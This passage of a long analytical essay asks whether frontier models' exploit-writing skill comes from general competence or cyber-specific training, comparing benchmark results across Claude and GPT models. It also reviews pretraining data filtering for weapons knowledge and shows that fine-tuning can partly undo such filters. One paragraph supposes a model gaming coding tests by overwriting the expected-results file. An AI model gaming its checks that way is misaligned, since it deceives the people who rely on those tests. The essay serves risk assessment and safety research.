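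Developing an exploit also takes specialised knowledge. Carlini and colleagues describe the work as mostly mechanical, a matter of combining techniques that security experts already understand well. But even a skilled programmer can't combine techniques they have never heard of. Shanghai AI Lab also holds that security tasks need specialised knowledge as well as general skill. The first premise is more accurate if it includes that knowledge, which a model can learn from security texts during pretraining.

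Persistence is a general skill and seems to account for much of the practical danger. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports a notice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combined penetration-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They could work more quickly, persistently and cheaply than before, but they exploited no new vulnerabilities. Some of that persistence presumably came from the penetration-testing software, which was designed for attacks.

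### Why developers might train for security anyway

The second premise is the least disputed. Businesses pay for models that can write programs, repair them and work for hours without help, and developers would want these abilities even if hacking did not exist.

Developers can also have ordinary commercial reasons to train models specifically for cybersecurity. Defenders want models that find and repair vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's $100 million in credits was meant to help with that work. A company that hopes to sell such a model has good reason to train it on security tasks. So a developer's having good reason to improve general programming is weak evidence that it did no cyber-specific training.

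### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Carlini and colleagues say where they think the skill came from, but they do not list the tasks Mythos Preview practised in post-training. Readers have to rely on the phrase "did not explicitly train", which is compatible with several kinds of training.

| What the training might have included | Could the developer still use the phrase? | Would offensive skill be a byproduct? |
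|---|---|---|
| Attack tasks, chosen to raise security scores | No | No |
| Finding and repairing vulnerabilities, to make a product for defenders | Arguably, if the phrase refers only to exploits | No, because this is cyber-specific training |
| A few security puzzles in a large collection of programming tasks | Probably | Debatable, because nobody chose them for security |
| Ordinary programming tasks and public writing about security | Yes | Yes, though the writing supplied part of the skill |

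The main rival explanation, in the top row, is that Mythos Preview may have been the first Claude model to receive serious reinforcement learning on attack tasks. This is a conjecture based on the published results, without inside knowledge of Anthropic's training. It is plausible because attacks, like capture-the-flag exercises, are easy to grade automatically, and there is a vast amount of open-source software to practise on. Developers had already built isolated environments for training coding agents, and they could have turned the security tests from their safety evaluations into training tasks with little extra work.

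The pattern of gains supports the same conclusion. Mythos Preview improved enormously in security, considerably in software engineering, and less in most other areas. Targeted reinforcement learning has produced similar sudden improvements before, for example in competition mathematics and programming. If it also produced these gains, other developers could catch up quickly, because they would need suitable training tasks more than a much larger model.

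Anthropic's statement contradicts this conjecture on any normal reading, and outsiders have no training records they could use to challenge it. There is also an innocent explanation for the sudden jump. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will succeed in about 0.6% of attempts (0.6 to the tenth power). If better general reasoning raises the figure to 90% per step, the model will succeed in about 35% of attempts, nearly sixty times as often. This is a simplification because real agents can notice a mistake and try again, but it shows how a moderate, broad improvement can look like a sudden jump in one demanding skill.

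If long chains of steps caused the leap, ordinary programming tasks of the same length and difficulty should show a similar leap. If only the security tasks show one, targeted training becomes a more likely explanation. The tasks would need to be hard for the older model, because a benchmark on which it already scores 80% leaves no room for a large jump.

Even under the rival explanation, general competence would matter. In reinforcement learning, a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, so it must already program well enough to complete an attack occasionally before practice can make it reliable. The disagreement is therefore about whether general skill was enough to produce the jump or only made it possible.

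Results from different versions of Mythos Preview help a little to locate the cause. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model from its training) completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the two checkpoints had the same pretraining, as versions of one model normally do, the improvement came from post-training. A model would be trained on attack tasks at that stage, but it also practises ordinary programming and long tasks then.

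Pretraining text is harder to classify, because it includes reports of old vulnerabilities and descriptions of how people exploited them. Carlini and colleagues credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, it occasionally referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore concentrated on zero-day vulnerabilities, which the model can't have read about. It couldn't have copied an exploit for those flaws, but it could still have learned the technique from its training text. If a developer collected this text only because it was on the web, it was not doing cyber-specific training, but the resulting skill would still come partly from security material, as well as from code, reasoning and autonomy.

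Programming tasks could also teach a model to think like an attacker. Sometimes the easiest way to pass a coding environment's tests is to find a loophole in them. A model might discover that it can overwrite the file containing the expected results. If the developer doesn't notice, training will reward the model for finding and exploiting an assumption that the system's designer forgot to enforce, as an intruder does with the badge program. It is unknown whether this contributed to Mythos Preview's skill, but it could happen in training that contained no security tasks. The skill would then be a byproduct of badly designed tests as much as of general competence, and a developer could reduce it by fixing the tests.

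### GPT-5.5 and the evidence from a second developer

OpenAI came close to Anthropic's result within weeks, which suggests that the result didn't depend on a special method. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. The older GPT-5.4 solved 52.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%.

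The gap between the two leading models is within the margin of error. It is also smaller than the difference between AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview, 73% in the earlier report and 68.6% in this one. On The Last Ones, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports 2 complete runs in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI's later article reports 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5, but by then the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had reached 6 in 10. Epoch AI considers the version of Mythos Preview released to partners much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and notes that several of the tests first used to compare them were too easy to show the difference.

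The Decoder presents the byproduct claim as AISI's conclusion from these results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* more cautiously reports that if offensive skill is emerging as a byproduct of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. This conditional warning leaves open whether the claim is true. AISI's tests measured what the finished models could do, so they could not have shown how OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5.

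A second strong model makes it less likely that the skill was peculiar to Anthropic. But competing companies often adopt similar training methods at about the same time, and both may have added security tasks to their training. OpenAI was interested in the security market. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI hackers will shake up cyber-security*, it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a restricted model for security work, a few days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The announcement doesn't show that GPT-5.5 had special training, or even that GPT-5.4-Cyber did, since a company can make such a version just by relaxing a model's refusals.

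Later official statements have the same limitation. The subtitle of NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) refers to the "unrelenting progress of frontier AI models", which could have happened with or without cyber-specific training.

### Whether security scores follow general scores

If offensive skill is a byproduct of general competence, generally more capable models should usually be better at attacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which involve exploits, into a single index and plotted it against models' release dates. Compared with the trend since early 2025, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

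A model can be ahead of the trend in security because it had special training or because it is ahead in everything. A chart of scores against dates can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would need to plot security scores against general ability to check whether Mythos Preview's score was unusually high for a model of its overall strength.

AISI's work on trends comes closer to such a comparison. It estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the limit was 16 minutes on AISI's security tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the longest time among leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that makes similar measurements for software engineering. The two abilities therefore grew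 at a similar pace, roughly sixfold a year for security and sevenfold for software engineering.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI could not tell how much better, because its test had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. This would suggest special training in security if software engineering had stayed on its trend. But including Mythos Preview in METR's series shortens the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4, and tests too short to measure the best models cannot reliably detect a difference.

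In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined many models' results on standard tests into a general capability score, then calculated how closely it correlated with the models' scores on tests intended to measure safety. They were concerned that developers might present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The same calculation would show whether a security benchmark measures anything beyond general ability, but even a very strong correlation would not show why the scores rise together.

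A little algebra shows the difficulty. Suppose a model's offensive score is

*O* = *aG* + *bT*

where *G* is its general skill, *T* is the amount of cyber-specific training it has had, and *a* and *b* are the contributions each makes. According to the byproduct claim, *T* is zero and *aG* explains the whole rise. But suppose developers give each new model more of every kind of training, so that *T* grows in proportion to *G* and equals *kG*. The formula becomes

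*O* = (*a* + *bk*)*G*

and a chart of offensive scores against general scores reveals only the sum *a* + *bk*. Let *k* be 1 and the slope of the chart be 1. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, cyber-specific training contributes nothing. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, it contributes four fifths of the skill. Both cases produce exactly the same chart, and adding more models that follow the same pattern won't help.

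The tests can also create a correlation. Capture-the-flag exercises and programming benchmarks both require a model to type commands, read error messages and keep track of files. If a new model is better at these tasks, its scores on both will rise, even if it has learned nothing about exploits. A weak correlation would not refute the byproduct claim either. Because an exploit depends on many steps, offensive scores may stay near zero through several generations of general improvement and then climb steeply.

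To test whether offensive skill comes from general competence or from targeted practice, researchers could give two copies of one pretrained model the same post-training, except that only one would practise security tasks. The copies would need equal amounts of practice overall, because extra training of any kind could make a model more persistent. If the copy without security practice developed exploits nearly as well, that would strongly support the byproduct claim. A large gap would show that targeted practice matters, though the weaker copy might still be a capable attacker. Pairs of models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are useful evidence to the extent that they meet these conditions.

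## Models trained with and without cyber tasks: what the comparison shows

No developer has published a controlled test of the byproduct claim on a leading model. The closest public substitute is the series of models that Anthropic released between April and September 2026. The company says it kept cyber tasks out of training for some of these models, and it ran many of the same security tests on each. This natural experiment is imperfect because the models also differ in ways that Anthropic has not disclosed.

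The models belong to three classes. Sonnet models are the cheapest, Opus models are more capable, and Mythos models are the most capable and go only to vetted partners. The public version of Mythos 5, called Fable 5, has the same weights but blocks most security work. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from tests with such safeguards switched off.

| Model | Release in 2026 | What Anthropic has said about cyber tasks in its training |
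|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April | It experimented with reducing cyber skill |
| Opus 4.8 | May | It intentionally avoided them |
| Mythos 5 | June | Nothing either way |
| Sonnet 5 | June | It did not deliberately train on them |
| Opus 5 | July | It intentionally avoided them |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Nothing either way |

Anthropic has made both a stronger and a weaker claim about keeping cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training. In the launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company wrote that it had "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, states that the company "did not deliberately train" it on them. The first wording suggests that somebody looked for security puzzles among the programming tasks and removed them, while the second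 would still be true if a few had been included by accident in a large collection. Under either wording, the model could still have been pretrained on text about security.

Both statements are still firmer than Anthropic's statement that it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to attack software. They are also harder to reconcile with hidden defensive training, since finding and repairing vulnerabilities is a cyber task.

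### Opus 4.7, the model Anthropic tried to weaken

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about a week after announcing Mythos Preview, whose cyber capabilities had made it too risky for general release. In a post quoted by ITPro, the company said that while training Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning that it tried to reduce them more than the model's other skills. Anthropic did not describe the method or the size of the effect in that statement.

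In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi summarised the results as showing that Opus 4.7 was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar in cyber skill. The Firefox test results are consistent with this. Opus 4.7 produced a full exploit in three of 250 trials (1.2%), and Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

Selectively reducing offensive skill would produce a model that improves in general but not in security. However, exploit scores can also stay near zero through a generation or two of general improvement. To show that its efforts made a difference, Anthropic would have to publish scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without them. Without those scores, Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that a developer can limit offensive skill and no evidence about how much other ability the model loses as a result.

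### Mixed results from Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5

Six weeks later, Opus 4.8 did better on most of the same tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports full exploits in 8.8% of the Firefox trials, up from 1.2% for Opus 4.7. It at least gained control of the processor's registers in 68.8% of trials, up from 35.2%. On CyberGym, which gives a model a description of a known vulnerability and asks for an input that triggers it, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.8% of the 1,507 tasks, compared with 73.1% for Opus 4.7. There was no clear gain on OSS-Fuzz, where the model has to find the flaws itself. Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest severity level on three targets, and Opus 4.8 reached it on none.

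Some of the rise from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 may not come from general improvement. If Anthropic suppressed cyber skill in Opus 4.7 and stopped doing so for Opus 4.8, that change would also have raised cyber skill, so the trend would look steeper than it would from general improvement alone.

Sonnet 5 is more awkward for the byproduct claim. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, the model is clearly better than Sonnet 4.6 at coding and at agentic work, and any cyber skill it has probably comes from general gains. Its security scores moved in both directions:

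| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16 | 3.07 | 4.18 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any finding | 31.6% | 54.5% |
| Firefox, at least partial success | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| CyberGym, vulnerabilities reproduced | 65.2% | 52.7% |

Sonnet 5's drop on CyberGym is too large to be chance with 1,507 tasks. It is also strange because Sonnet 5 improved a great deal on OSS-Fuzz, which tests a similar skill with less help. The testing software or the way Sonnet 5 approaches that kind of task could explain the difference, but Anthropic does not explain it. Better general coding did not raise every security score. Sonnet 5 also produced no full exploits on Firefox or ExploitBench, so a model can be a good programming assistant in mid-2026 and still fail at the last stage of an attack.

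### How Anthropic tested Opus 5

Opus 5 is the best case for the comparison because Anthropic found it comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead of them on some. The company gave it five security tests, which differ in how much help the model gets and how much it has to accomplish.

On ExploitBench, the model gets a vulnerable version of Chrome's V8 engine and the patch that repairs it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It can collect up to 16 flags, each for a step in the progression from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. A checking program repeats each claimed step with the memory arranged differently, which catches a model that has hard-coded an address from one lucky run. The model gets ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws. In five of those attempts, the testing software tells it to continue if it stops early.

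The OSS-Fuzz test for these models has about 830 entry points, all in programs that Anthropic knows can crash, but the model gets no hint of where the flaw is. A result at the highest of the five severity levels shows a path to a working exploit, though someone would still have to complete it.

For the Firefox test, Anthropic sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 groups. The model being tested must decide which are worth pursuing, then build an exploit that copies a secret file. It gets half credit for controlling the registers.

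CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, tests models on whole cyber operations. The model has to plan a multi-stage attack on a simulated network, choose between possible paths and recover from mistakes, while monitoring software responds and simulated employees go about their work. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so a model can't have read the solutions. Anthropic used nine of them.

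For each flaw in a version of ExploitGym with 869 flaws, the model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw. It must then use the flaw to run unauthorised code and read a secret. Anthropic gave the models either two or six hours.

### Five tests and several different answers

The last column of the table shows Opus 5's score as a share of Mythos 5's, calculated from Anthropic's figures. This is a simple measure of how close the two models are.

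| Measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any finding | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| Firefox, at least partial success | 87.2% | 90.0% | 97% |
| ExploitBench, average flags with reminders | 10.14 | 10.80 | 94% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 52.4% | 88.4% | 59% |
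| OSS-Fuzz, highest severity | 4 | 13 | 31% |

People could use figures from the same test to argue either that leaving cyber tasks out of training makes no difference (the 99%) or that it removes most of the danger (the 31%).

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a measure counts unfinished work. Suppose one model collects 10 of the 16 ExploitBench flags in every run and never completes an exploit, while another collects all 16 in half its runs and 4 in the other half. Both average 10 flags, but only the second model would be much use to an attacker. The real figures show a milder version of this difference, with Opus 5 collecting 94% as many flags as Mythos 5 but completing only 75% as many exploits.

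The Firefox results show at what stage models fail. Each trial that ends in a full exploit also counts as a partial success, so dividing the number of full exploits by the number of partial successes gives the share of partly successful trials in which the model completed the exploit.

| Model | At least partial success | Full exploit | Share of starts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
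| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |

Mythos 5 almost never fails once it controls the registers, whereas Opus 5 fails four times in ten after reaching that point. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them. The claim about exploitation is well supported, but the Firefox test can't support the claim about finding vulnerabilities because the model receives the crashes at the start. Opus 5 is also nearly as good as Mythos 5 at gaining control of the registers, which is an early stage of exploitation.

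The evidence about finding flaws therefore rests on OSS-Fuzz, which may be too easy or too limited to separate the best models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a stronger successor to Mythos 5, reports that the model found flaws in 78.7% of the targets. Three models with very different records in exploitation all scored close to 80%. They may be equally good at finding flaws, or the test conditions may prevent any model from finding flaws in the remaining fifth of the targets. In the second case, a harder set of targets might reveal a gap between the models.

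The 31% figure is based on only 17 top scores, 4 from one model and 13 from the other. If each had been equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in twenty. The Firefox gap, 131 exploits against 221, is far too large to be explained by chance.

### A sixfold rise without cyber tasks

Opus 5 is worse at exploitation than Mythos 5 but much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It produced 131 full exploits on Firefox, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8, a roughly sixfold increase in two months. On ExploitBench, complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. According to Anthropic, neither Opus model was trained on cyber tasks.

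If that account is right, the results show that a model can become good at writing exploits without cyber-specific training. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, 10.14 flags against 9.90, though it produced fewer full exploits on Firefox. In less than four months, Anthropic came close to matching the skill that had led it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, while trying not to train for it. Mythos Preview's own skill might still have come from practice on attacks.

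The improvement in finding flaws is harder to measure, because Anthropic has published two incompatible figures for Opus 4.8. In its reports on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Opus 4.8 found something on 38.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. In its reports on Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 found something on 61.5% and nothing on 38.5%, so one pair of reports seems to have successes and failures swapped. The higher figure is more plausible, because Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5, which found something on 54.5%, slightly below Opus 4.8. If the higher figure is correct, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8's share by less than a third, rather than doubling it.

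The rise also varies with the kind of attack. On CyScenarioBench, Opus 5 completed 33.7% of the challenges, about two fifths more than the 24.4% Opus 4.8 completed. Opus 4.8 was already fairly competent at planning an operation, so there was less room to improve than on Firefox.

### No clear gap inside a simulated network

AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges and reached a different conclusion from Anthropic's. According to AISI's findings, which Anthropic published, the model performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

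AISI also used a newer range, Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has some basic protection, including anti-virus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 got further than any other, to step 22 of 23, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial plant, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished that range.

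These results suggest that leaving out cyber tasks did little to weaken the other half of offensive skill, moving through a network. AISI builds its ranges around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Attacking such a range depends less on inventing exploits than on persisting and keeping track of what has already failed, both of which long programming tasks teach.

Results on CyScenarioBench partly contradict this, since Opus 5 reached only 72% of Mythos 5's score. The benchmark has more active defences than AISI's ranges, where alarms trigger no response, so it may require an ability that Opus 5 lacks. The disagreement could also be noise, because CyScenarioBench has only nine challenges and AISI's test had only ten attempts per range. AISI's judgement is also limited to small company networks with weak security, and it assumes the attacker already has a way in.

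### Why Opus 5 might lag behind Mythos 5

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the gap in exploitation partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid cyber training. That is the natural reading, but it assumes that Mythos 5 had such training, which Anthropic has not said. Anthropic's report says Mythos 5 was trained on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then post-trained to be a well-behaved assistant. The description for Opus 5 is almost identical. Neither the description of Mythos 5's training nor the report's cybersecurity chapter mentions whether the model practised security tasks.

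Anthropic's own statements make it harder to attribute the later model's weaker Firefox results to a lack of cyber tasks in training. The company wrote in April that Mythos Preview became a skilled attacker purely through general improvement. If that is right, it is not obvious why a later model would need cyber tasks to match it. Either Mythos Preview benefited from some training that the April statement didn't count as explicit, or the later model lags for another reason.

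Size is the most obvious other cause. *Behold Mythos!* and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, two articles from the education company DeepLearning.AI, list both models' number of weights, architecture and training methods as undisclosed. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which is consistent with it being smaller, but companies also set prices for commercial reasons. A larger network can usually retain more of the rare facts in its pretraining data. Exploit development depends on such facts, such as how a particular program arranges its memory, so size could matter more there than in everyday programming.

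The biology results give this explanation some support. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 stronger than the other model in work relevant to new biological weapons, although the two scored similarly on the automated tests. Leaving out cyber tasks can't explain an advantage in biology, which looks more like a general difference that ordinary tests are too coarse to detect.

A small difference in how reliably the two models complete each step could explain the whole gap in their Firefox scores, without any special training for Mythos 5. In a chain of ten steps, a model that gets each step right 94% of the time finishes about 54% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 90%. Those rates are close to the two models' scores.

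If this explanation is right, the same small difference should also hold Opus 5 back on long programming tasks, which are chains too. But in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic claims the best results yet on Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA, its examples of coding and knowledge-work tests, while conceding that the model remains behind Mythos 5 in security. A deficit confined largely to exploits suggests a cause specific to exploits. That cause might be practice on cyber tasks or the rare knowledge that a bigger model retains, and the published scores can't show which.

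The comparison has other weaknesses as well:

- Opus 5's training data includes text generated by other models. If a Mythos model wrote any of it, Opus 5 may have picked up some of that model's habits second-hand, even from examples that had nothing to do with security.
- A time limit favours a quick model. Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym when both have two hours, and thezvi describes Opus 5 as faster than Fable 5. ExploitBench limits the number of turns instead, which removes most of this advantage.
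- On ExploitGym, a model also judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw. A lenient judge would raise its own score.
- Anthropic ran all five tests and designed two of them, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox. It also benefits from the result. A model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly is one it can sell to programmers with fewer restrictions, and it did allow every user of Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities.

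Lack of effort is a less likely cause of the gap. A model without practice in attacking might give up sooner, which would reflect disposition rather than capability, but this could account for only a small part of it. Reminders to keep trying raised Opus 5's average on ExploitBench only from 9.62 flags to 10.14, and Mythos 5 gained a little less from them.

### What Mythos 5.1 adds

Mythos 5.1, released in September, widened the gap with Opus 5 in exploitation. Anthropic reports that it produced full exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox trials and in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, compared with 99 runs for Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 also reached the highest severity on 17 OSS-Fuzz targets. As a percentage of the best available score, Opus 5's score therefore fell within six weeks from 59% to 53% on Firefox, and from 75% to 45% for full exploits on ExploitBench.

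If Anthropic were training its Mythos models on attacks and keeping such tasks away from the Opus line, that would explain this growing gap. A general improvement in Mythos 5.1, which its coding and scientific results indicate, would explain it equally well. Anthropic doesn't mention cyber tasks in its accounts of the model's training and cyber skill.

Even testers with early access have trouble with this kind of question. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research and found an unusually strong result on a task about speeding up the training of a small language model. In the assessment Anthropic published, METR could say only that it was plausible that the model's training had been optimised for similar tasks.

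### Training for defence: Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has said more about an earlier case in which it did train for security. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small research team worked on the defensive skills of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team concentrated on finding and patching vulnerabilities in code and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. It avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

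Sonnet 4.5 matched or surpassed Opus 4.1, an older and more expensive model, at finding vulnerabilities and other security tasks. It also did well at capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant usually plays the attacker, as one would expect if defensive practice carries over to attack. But Sonnet 4.5 was also a better programmer than its predecessors, and Anthropic published no version without the defensive training. The case therefore shows that a developer can choose defensive tasks for training, but not how much offensive skill the model gained from them.

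If Sonnet 4.6 inherited some of this training and Sonnet 5 did not, that may also help explain Sonnet 5's poor result on CyberGym, which tests the ability to reproduce known vulnerabilities. This is a guess, but if it is correct, cyber-specific training adds skills that general improvement doesn't automatically replace, at least in a mid-sized model.

### Training for attack: OpenAI's worst-case study

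In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested how dangerous further training could make them. Users can do such training themselves, so the skill of the released version is a poor guide to what a determined misuser could get from it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The model practised relevant biology tasks with access to a web browser, and capture-the-flag security challenges in a programming environment.

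The specially trained model still did worse in both fields than OpenAI o3, a closed general-purpose model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in these fields under its safety rules. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biology capability available, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art.

Targeted practice therefore failed to make up for a difference in general competence, as one would expect if reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. The result is limited evidence for the byproduct claim because OpenAI was testing its own product, a criminal group or a government might spend more on training, and o3's training may have included security tasks. The models are also more than a year old, and extra practice could do much more for a model that already finishes half of its exploits.

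Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Giving a copy of it a modest amount of practice on exploits would help show why it trails Mythos 5. If it caught up quickly, its general training had already supplied nearly all the skill it needed, and avoiding cyber tasks had left out only a little final training. If it stayed well behind, size or some deeper difference between the models would be the better explanation. Only Anthropic can run this experiment, because the weights are closed.

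## Keeping a capability out: filtering and isolating training data

Anthropic says it avoided giving Opus 5 cyber tasks to practise on, but its pretraining data could still have included thousands of accounts of old attacks. Data filtering removes such material before training starts. If a model never learns a subject, developers don't have to make it unlearn that subject later, and someone who downloads the weights can't extract the knowledge.

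The results so far are encouraging, but nearly all of them concern facts about biology, medicine and weapons. Writing an exploit takes facts too, but it also takes a lot of reasoning about code, a skill no developer would want to leave out of a model.

### How to build a filter

The developer first chooses a domain to remove and decides which neighbouring subjects to keep. The border between them is partly a matter of choice. For example, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology. They counted virology and neurology as medicine, but not public health or psychiatry.

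The developer then trains a classifier on examples of both kinds of text. The classifier scores each document by how likely it is to belong to the target domain, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

Suppose that 50 documents in a collection of 1,000 are hazardous. At a high threshold, the classifier might flag 30 documents, 27 of them hazardous. Its precision is good, because most of the documents it flags are hazardous, but its recall is poor, because it misses the other 23. At a low threshold, it might flag 120 documents and catch 48 of the 50, but the developer would also lose 72 harmless documents, mostly those closest in content to the hazardous ones.

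Finally, the developer trains one model from scratch on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text. The filtered model should do worse on the target domain and equally well on everything else, including closely related subjects.

### Filtering facts about weapons

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled collection of dangerous documents, so they used language models to write one. They compared six classification methods, from simple matching against a list of dangerous names to a large language model given written instructions.

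Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the synthetic documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining collection. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, did nearly as well. When the researchers filtered the data with both in sequence, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A classifier's test score is therefore a poor substitute for training a model and testing what it has learned.

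With the small classifier alone, Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction in harmful capability. This figure needs some explanation. The test was multiple choice with four options, so guessing would get 25% right. The unfiltered model scored 33.7%, which is 8.7 points above guessing, and the filtered model scored 30.8%, which is 5.8 points above. Filtering removed a third of the margin over guessing:

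1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

In absolute terms, the filtered model's score on weapons knowledge fell by 2.9 percentage points, which is more than the margins of error. Its scores on natural science, code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model had so little weapons knowledge that the experiment can't show how much filtering would remove from a model that had a lot.

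In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and tested filters meant to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used a language model to compile a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these keywords and were kept without further checks. In the full version of the filter, a classifier then processed the remaining documents, and those classified as harmless were returned to the training data. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed all the flagged documents. Even the full version used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

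They also found that the usual test, WMDP-Bio, was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they hid the options and checked which answer the model rated most probable. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities. However, the filter's keywords came from documents that the test's makers had assembled, so the filter was unusually well matched to the test.

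The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, and they still performed worse than the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone able to do this could also train for longer. They think good data would be harder to obtain, since creating the WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000.

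Leading developers could repeat these experiments on much larger models, but they disclose little about what they filter. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, calls them "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI does report filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model.

Even a well-documented filter is hard to assess without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed,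 so it is impossible to tell how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning recovered.
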